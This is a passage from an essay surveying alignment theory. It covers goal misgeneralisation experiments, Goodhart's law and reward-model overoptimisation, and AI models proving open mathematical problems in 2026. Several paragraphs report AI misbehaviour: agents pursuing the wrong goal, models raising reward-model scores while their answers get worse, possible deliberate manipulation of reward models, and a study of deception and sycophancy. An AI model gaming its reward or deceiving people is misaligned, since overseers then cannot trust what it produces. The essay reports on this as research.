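Goal misgeneralisation means that an AI system stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests.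 During training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

This resembles Goodhart's law, since "move right" is a proxy that matches "get the coin" only in some situations. But the trainers rewarded exactly what they wanted, not a proxy for it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define the problem partly by this contrast, writing that it can arise "even when the specification is correct". The proxy also failed in the coin game because the experimenters moved the coin, not because of harder optimisation.

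One experiment by Shah and colleagues fits the law better. An agent earned rewards by chopping trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. At first it chopped so badly that getting better was always worthwhile. Then it became good enough to cut down nearly all the trees, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to chop less. The agent's growing skill took it out of the range where chopping as fast as possible was a sound policy, much as in extremal Goodhart.

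Goodhart's law describes some cases of goal misgeneralisation and fits others only loosely. It also does not seem to have been the main source of the experiments. Langosco and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and others for the worry that a trained system's objectives are hard to predict, and one of their maze experiments carries out an idea of Hubinger's. The experiment with keys and chests came from another earlier proposal. People had thought of the problem before anyone demonstrated it, which supports Manheim's general claim quite well, but his example credits the wrong concept.

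The four kinds have been more useful in research on reward models, which are AI models that predict how highly people would rate an answer. Developers train other models to score well on them, but after a point the answers get worse while the scores keep rising. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the taxonomy to interpret its measurements of this effect. The adversarial kind helps identify a limit on the results, because the models in the study were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and the measured pattern might not hold for models that can. But the experiments could not be expected to distinguish the causal kind from the regressional kind.

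Formal results came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes the 2018 paper as separating cases without fully formalising the problem. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a very simple model where the measured score is the true value plus an error. Suppose the true value and the error are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. For any given score, the average true value is then half the score. Someone who picks an option with a score of 4 gets 2 on average, which is disappointing, but a higher score is still better.

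The result changes if large errors are more common. If the errors follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the average true value is about 1 at a score of 3, about 0.2 at a score of 20 and about 0.1 at a score of 40. The highest scores come almost entirely from huge errors, so beyond a certain point, choosing a higher score gives a lower true value on average. This result is more specific than the proverb's general warning about targets, because it identifies something to check, which is how often the measure is badly wrong.

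The taxonomy's contribution to reward models is closest to the fifth of Gowers's seven kinds of help, where definitions from one area suggest how to organise another. Its contribution to goal misgeneralisation is at most the sixth kind, a habit of asking which proxy a system might have learned. Hubinger's contribution does not fit the list. He and his colleagues anticipated something that experiments later found, and pure mathematicians have less need of that kind of help.

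### Separate agendas begin to meet

If conceptual work is making progress, people who start from different places should sometimes arrive at the same ideas. Abram Demski reported in *Research Reflections* (2025) that this had begun to happen. For most of his decade in AI safety, research partners had slowly drifted apart because each had to rely on personal taste. Then in spring 2025, after a conference on agent foundations, several colleagues' projects began to seem relevant to his own.

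His best example is a paper called *Condensation* by Sam Eisenstat, on the nature of concepts. Eisenstat disagrees philosophically with Wentworth's theory of natural abstractions, which concerns the high-level concepts that different minds are likely to share, but Demski considers the paper a mathematical leap forward for Wentworth's programme. Demski had written a paper that summer using a similar algebra of random variables, but he decided that Eisenstat's definitions were better and hoped to rewrite his work using them. A commenter had noticed that the same tools kept turning up in different agendas, but did not yet know what connected them.

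Demski warns that others may not share his impression, and the evidence is weaker than in Turing's case. Church and Turing had worked separately, and Turing proved that their definitions agreed. Demski and his colleagues talk to one another regularly, which could make their ideas converge whether or not the ideas are right. His plan to rewrite his paper is more convincing evidence, because if two theories can share one set of definitions, the next person has less to learn.

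Ngo, who now works on agent foundations, argued in his retrospective that the field was the only part of alignment still consistently aiming at deep scientific progress. By contrast, he wrote, a senior researcher at Anthropic had told him that the best way to follow progress on alignment was to use Claude and see how aligned it was. In the discussion under the retrospective, a defender of agent foundations compared what the field might achieve to expected utility theory, which derives a general rule for choosing under uncertainty from a few assumptions about consistent preferences. A sceptic thought that intelligence was probably too complicated for such a theory. The reply was that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin.

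Expected utility theory is a good example of what success would look like, but it is weak evidence of how likely success is because, as Altair's critic noted, people remember the theories that worked. One of the most sceptical comments came from a researcher whom the paper on FairBot-style cooperation credits for its main result. The researcher saw little connection between agent foundations and the AI that companies were building, called agent foundations "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy, and was happy to leave the question of funding to others.

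### Three questions to ask of a concept

Gowers's defence of combinatorics suggests a test that both sides could apply to a concept: whether it reduces what people have to remember, whether it transfers to cases its inventors did not have in mind, and whether it has helped anyone solve a problem.

Goal misgeneralisation does well on all three. One definition covers the coin, the keys and the trees, and it applies to language models too. Shah and colleagues prompted the model Gopher with ten worked examples, each of which included questions about two unknown values before the sum. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher still produced the question "What's 6?" The concept also suggests a remedy, which is to train on cases where the proxy and the goal differ. In the coin game, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour.

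Conceptual work can also help people avoid the wrong fix. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans with one model to predict the outcomes of its actions and another to evaluate those outcomes. If the system behaves badly in new situations because the second model is wrong, the obvious repair of improving its predictions will only help it pursue the wrong goal more competently.

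Goodhart's law easily passes the first two parts of the test and arguably passes the third in part, because of the result about large errors. *Condensation* may soon pass the first if Demski's rewriting works, but no one has yet shown that it can help with a problem from outside the theory. That isn't a reason to abandon it, because the test measures only what a concept has done so far.

Alice would also get more credit under the test than she does from the funders Wentworth describes. She spent months on eliciting latent knowledge without producing results, but she learned why the problem is hard. If she can explain that well enough to save the next person those months, she has made progress by Gowers's standard.

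## What changed when AI began to solve open problems, 2026

The ex-topologist who predicted in 2022 that alignment would eventually need problem-solvers assumed they would be people. In 2026 AI models began to solve famous open problems in mathematics. If a model can supply the proof, researchers need to know how much of their work a proof would finish.

### From Ramsey numbers to the Riemann hypothesis

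In May, OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved a conjecture of Erdős. In August it followed with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results on problems where nobody had made progress on the main question for at least a decade. OpenAI said finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total.

One of the ten is related to the Ramsey problem that Gowers defended in 2000. It allows k colours instead of two and forbids only triangles whose three sides share a colour. The question is how many points one can link before such a triangle becomes unavoidable.

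An older construction labels each point with a string of digits from 0 to 4 and arranges the five digits around a pentagon. The colour of a link depends on the first place where its two labels differ. Each place has its own two colours, one for digits that are neighbours on the pentagon and one for digits that are not. Any three corners of a pentagon include both a neighbouring pair and a non-neighbouring pair, so no triangle gets a single colour. With 20 colours the labels can have ten digits, which is enough for 9,765,625 points, and every two extra colours multiply that by five. OpenAI's model proved that the largest possible number of points eventually outgrows any exponential rate of this kind.

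On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model was given about 4,000 problems and spent an average of three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on each result. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved. Four days after the release, 42% had a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI had withdrawn three.

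The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed. A unique game is a set of variables with rules linking pairs of them, where the value of one variable in a pair fixes the value of the other. If all the rules can be satisfied together, it is easy to find a solution by trying each value for one variable and following the consequences. But when a few rules may fail, Khot conjectured, it is NP-hard to distinguish games where nearly all the rules can hold together from games where hardly any can. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can quickly check. Scott Aaronson explained in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that, as a result, for many optimisation problems it is NP-hard to find approximations even slightly better than those a standard method gives.

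The Riemann hypothesis came next. It concerns the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The hypothesis is that these zeros all have real part 1/2. In October OpenAI's model had shown that none has a real part above 7/8. Ignoring smaller factors, that result bounds the error in the predicted number of primes below 10^16 by about 10^14, while the hypothesis lowers the bound to about 10^8.

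On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, obtained with the company's AI and written in 17.4 million lines of Lean (Aaronson, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). According to Häggström's *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026), the model's explanation in ordinary mathematical language ran to more than 250,000 pages. The communities that maintain Lean and its main library soon verified the proof (Zvi, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

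### Gowers's test

Gowers wrote *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) on 12 August, a few days after OpenAI's ten results. He had once worked on the multicolour Ramsey problem and had not necessarily expected to see it solved in his lifetime. He called the results "extraordinarily impressive", but noted that almost all of the most famous problems AI had solved had been settled by examples or counterexamples.

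Gowers was not satisfied with the explanation that models are good at finding examples, because logical form does not determine what counts as an example. Vinogradov's theorem is that every odd number beyond some number N is a sum of three primes. Formally, this is a claim that such an N exists, but nobody would call N an example, since all the difficulty lies in the primes. Gluskin proved in 1981 that in every dimension there are two normed spaces about as different from each other as the known limit allows. His result has a very similar form, but the pair of spaces clearly is an example. He found it by choosing the spaces at random, much as Erdős had chosen his colouring.

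Gowers therefore looked at methods of finding examples. Models can draw on a great deal of mathematics and work fast, so they can try many ideas that a person would think unpromising. That suits some methods, such as running through the standard examples or picking at random. Other methods, such as making a guess, working out why it failed and correcting it, require a sense of whether an approach is making progress, which he called a "nose". ChatGPT did not seem to him to have one yet. He would read in its output that his question had been reduced to a narrower one, which sounded promising until it had happened five times without obvious progress.

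He suggested that models might be slow to acquire it because they learn from published proofs, which leave out the wrong turns, and because their speed gives them less incentive to avoid wrong turns. But he thought they probably would acquire it, perhaps within a year or two. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* (2026) defended him against coverage that had made him sound more dismissive than he was.

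Gowers also said that a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem would convince him. That problem can be stated using a version of the card game Set in which each card has n features, each with three possible values. Three cards form a set if, on every feature, they are all alike or all different. The problem is to find the largest number of cards one can lay out without a set among them. There are 3^n cards, and for decades the best upper bounds were only slightly smaller. The 2016 proof lowered the bound to about 2.756^n. Its method was unlike anything Gowers had thought of trying, and people rushed to find other uses for it.

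Gowers's observation about counterexamples held for less than two months. Leech and colleagues classify only 78 of October's 372 results, or 21%, as counterexamples. Gowers had been talking about the most famous results, but those now include proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis. He had also argued that models could not yet be better than people at everything, because their speed would then have produced many more results. Eight weeks later, OpenAI released the 722 manuscripts on the recommendation of an advisory group that included him.

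The Unique Games proof comes closest to passing the cap-set test. In hardness proofs of this kind, each variable's value is written in a long, redundant code so that a test can catch cheating by checking only a few places. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, wrote to her husband, Aaronson, that the model's paper contains a new invention, a "completely new bizarre code". She compared it to the work of aliens and found the paper impossible to read without AI help. By 10 November she had given a three-hour talk on it. According to Aaronson's *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (2026), she explained where attempts with two older codes had got stuck and how the new, tree-based code gets round their limitations.

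This fits badly with the summer's picture of models trying familiar ideas until one works. But Gowers also wanted a method that would seem natural in hindsight, and Moshkovitz still suspected there might be a proof with a more natural code. She did not reach one major part of the argument in her three hours, and other experts were still writing versions that people could follow. The October paper on the zeta function describes its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible, which would make it less original. But it also contains a new sieve, and other papers have already built on its result.

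### Theorems without ideas

Nobody could yet apply the test to the Riemann proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." A second version of the proof, posted on 25 November, had about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, but it was still a list of checked steps and not an explanation.

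David Bessis, a former research mathematician, had worried about such a case months earlier. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, he imagined an AI lab spending billions of dollars on the Riemann hypothesis and producing a two-million-line Lean proof. He did not expect exactly that to happen, and the real proof was almost nine times as long.

Bessis argues that the product of mathematics was always understanding, and that theorems were a convenient way to measure it. His own reputation rests on solving a classical conjecture, but the hard part was a pair of definitions in a different manuscript that he never submitted to a journal. Others later used them in a 700-page book. Mathematicians could reward him for the theorem without much harm, because a person could hardly have proved it without the new concepts. An AI model might be able to prove such a theorem without them, because it has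 been trained on far more text than anyone has read and can find unnoticed connections between existing ideas. It can then solve a problem without producing a concept that others can use.

In his example from early 2026, the company Math Inc had used AI to turn Maryna Viazovska's theorems on sphere packing into 200,000 lines of Lean. Volunteers had been working on the same project for years, and wanted general definitions that would fit into Lean's shared library. The company's file had no such definitions, but the company got the credit for being first, which left little reward for doing the more useful work. The rush in October had a similar cause. *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone of their own after hearing rumours of an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture.

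In 2000 Gowers valued the problem of R(k) because he expected any solution to bring a new technique. Bessis worries that this expectation applied only to human solvers.

Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls theorems the "residue" of mathematical work. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, want to reserve the word "proof" for arguments that people can share and understand. This seems too strict, because it would leave the Riemann hypothesis unproved even though everyone can now rely on it and the many theorems that assumed it now hold without that assumption. Terence Tao's proposal, which McBurnett also quotes, would keep the word but give mathematicians less credit for being first and more for finding a result's "right proof rather than its first proof".

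In *Math after AI*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak warns that anyone who believes AI is inherently incapable of posing problems, writing exposition or building theories will be disappointed. He agrees that solving open problems was never the only contribution that mattered, and that people remember Euclid mainly for organising what others had found. Solving an open problem was just the easiest way to verify that somebody had done something new and interesting. But he expects AI to learn to organise its findings too, and to make them intelligible through abstraction.

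Barak offers history but little evidence about current models. Even so, Bessis does not really disagree. He thinks machines will probably overtake people in every kind of mathematical creativity eventually, though he expects this to happen much later with concepts than with problems. He quotes Daniel Litt's observation from February that people invent useful objects and terms as they write a proof, while the models "usually just plow ahead". By October a model had invented a code, though it had not managed to explain it.

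### What a proof oracle would do for alignment

At the theory conference ILIAD in 2026, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky questioned whether anybody's alignment agenda was waiting for a mathematical problem to be solved. One attendee, who runs a small mathematical research lab, responded in an August 2026 forum post, *Scrying, Modeling, and Nerdsnipe*. The attendee admits that nobody has explained how even a proof oracle, an imagined tool that returns a proof of any provable statement, would lead to safe superintelligent AI.

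The author thinks most of the mathematics has an indirect purpose, and calls this indirect use "scrying", after the practice of staring into a mirror or crystal to learn about something else. MIRI's deconfusion work on Löb's theorem and logical induction is one example. Research on debate similarly uses theorems from complexity theory as a source of ideas about arguments in ordinary language.

Modelling is more direct. A researcher might study how a training algorithm behaves on a simplified neural network, then work up to theorems about real ones. If the theorems predict the wrong behaviour, the researcher finds out. Scrying has no such check, and the author concedes that there is no theory of which subjects are worth studying. The main danger is "nerdsnipe", where the mathematics becomes so absorbing that people forget why they took it up. The author thinks this has already happened to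 academic learning theory, which turned useful starting points into high-status open problems. Altair's critic had a similar complaint about agent foundations.

A commenter described famous mathematical problems as bets. People choose a problem because they expect solving it to require a theory, and they lose the bet if standard techniques turn out to be enough. The commenter suspected this had happened unusually often with AI proofs, but did not entirely trust mathematicians who said so, because many of them had reasons to play down the results.

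If the mathematics is there to give people ideas, it matters what form an answer takes. The post compares three imagined tools:

- A yes-or-no oracle says whether a statement is provable. It would help a theory-builder check which definitions lead to interesting theorems, but the author doubts that it would speed up their own research much, because they get their next conjectures from the proofs of the last ones.
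- A proof oracle would be substantially more useful. The author worries, though, that researchers who only read proofs would get less practice at thinking in the terms of the subject.
- A textbook oracle would write a good introduction to any mathematical topic on request. The author calls this a "game changer", and says that reading a textbook on computational complexity gave them new concepts for thinking about intelligence, although they had done little research in the area. (Barak is one of that book's two authors.)

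With the first tool, the oracle, one could answer Levine's question about FairBot but learn nothing about what happens with a slightly different program. One could ask whether two FairBots cooperate at every limit on proof length above 500,000, then use each answer to halve the remaining range. If the smallest number for which the answer is yes is below a million, 20 questions will find it. Nobody could use any of the three tools to decide what corrigibility should mean until they had some candidate definitions to try.

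Gowers's own childhood gives some support to the worry about practice. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), he recalls trying to prove Fermat's last theorem at about 11. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those, and eventually noticed a pattern. The cubes 1, 8, 27 and 64 differ by 7, 19 and 37, which differ by 12 and 18, which differ by 6. For nth powers, the process ends at n!, the product of the numbers from 1 to n. He made no progress on Fermat's last theorem, but he would not have discovered this pattern if an oracle had given him the proof.

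The post predicted that as models' reasoning grew harder to read, they would become better yes-or-no oracles than proof oracles. The Riemann proof fits that prediction well, since it settled the question long before anyone could learn from the argument. OpenAI's model solved fewer than one in ten of the problems it was given in October, but its failures are less informative than an oracle's would be, because they do not show that the other problems have no proof.

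### Whether to pay for more theory

Some alignment researchers want to spend much more on AI-assisted theory now that AI has made proofs easier to produce. They expect AI to get good at mathematics before it gets equally good at AI research, which would leave a period when people could check and understand AI systems faster than the systems improved. Guarantees help safety more than capabilities, because developers can make models more capable by trial and error, but safety requires something that works every time. On this view, the shortage is of good specifications, meaning precise statements of what a system should do, and of organisations that could turn $100 million of computing into useful mathematics.

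Sceptics reply that most of the work usually comes before the proof, in turning a scientific or philosophical problem into a mathematical one. They say there are hardly any well-defined problems whose solutions would help much with very capable AI, and they would rather have better concepts than more guarantees. One sceptic also points out that theory has contributed little to deep learning over the past twenty years. Supporters of the spending accept much of this, but answer that quick, easy proofs would make concepts easier to find, because a researcher could propose a definition and see its consequences almost at once.

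That seems right for questions that are already close to mathematics. For example, someone who wants to break a neural network into separate circuits can try several definitions of a circuit and discard those with absurd consequences. It helps less with a question such as which moral views people would converge on, where it is unclear what to formalise. In the terms of the 2022 discussion, AI has made the problem-solver's work easier sooner than expected, and most of the work that is still hard belongs to the theory-builder.

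### Which research tasks AI does well

In a comment that Zvi reproduces, Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Some alignment work can be tested in this way. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents tried to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But someone had already identified the ten failures and decided how to measure them.

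AI models have done less well at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of safety proposals and asked them to choose the better one in each. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would score 50%, give or take about five points, so even 60% is weak evidence of judgement. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models. Although these were much better at mathematics, two scored near chance and one scored below it.

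*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), published in between, supports the opposite view. It tested how well Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them, so programming skill could not decide the outcome. Compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts, the model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

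Choosing the next experiment looks a lot like the "nose" that Gowers found missing in August. In *TasteVal* the model saw the results of each experiment before choosing the next, whereas in *TASTE* it had only the proposals and was scored on its agreement with experts, who could themselves be wrong. Wentworth's Alice was in the second situation when deciding whether to spend another few months on eliciting latent knowledge.
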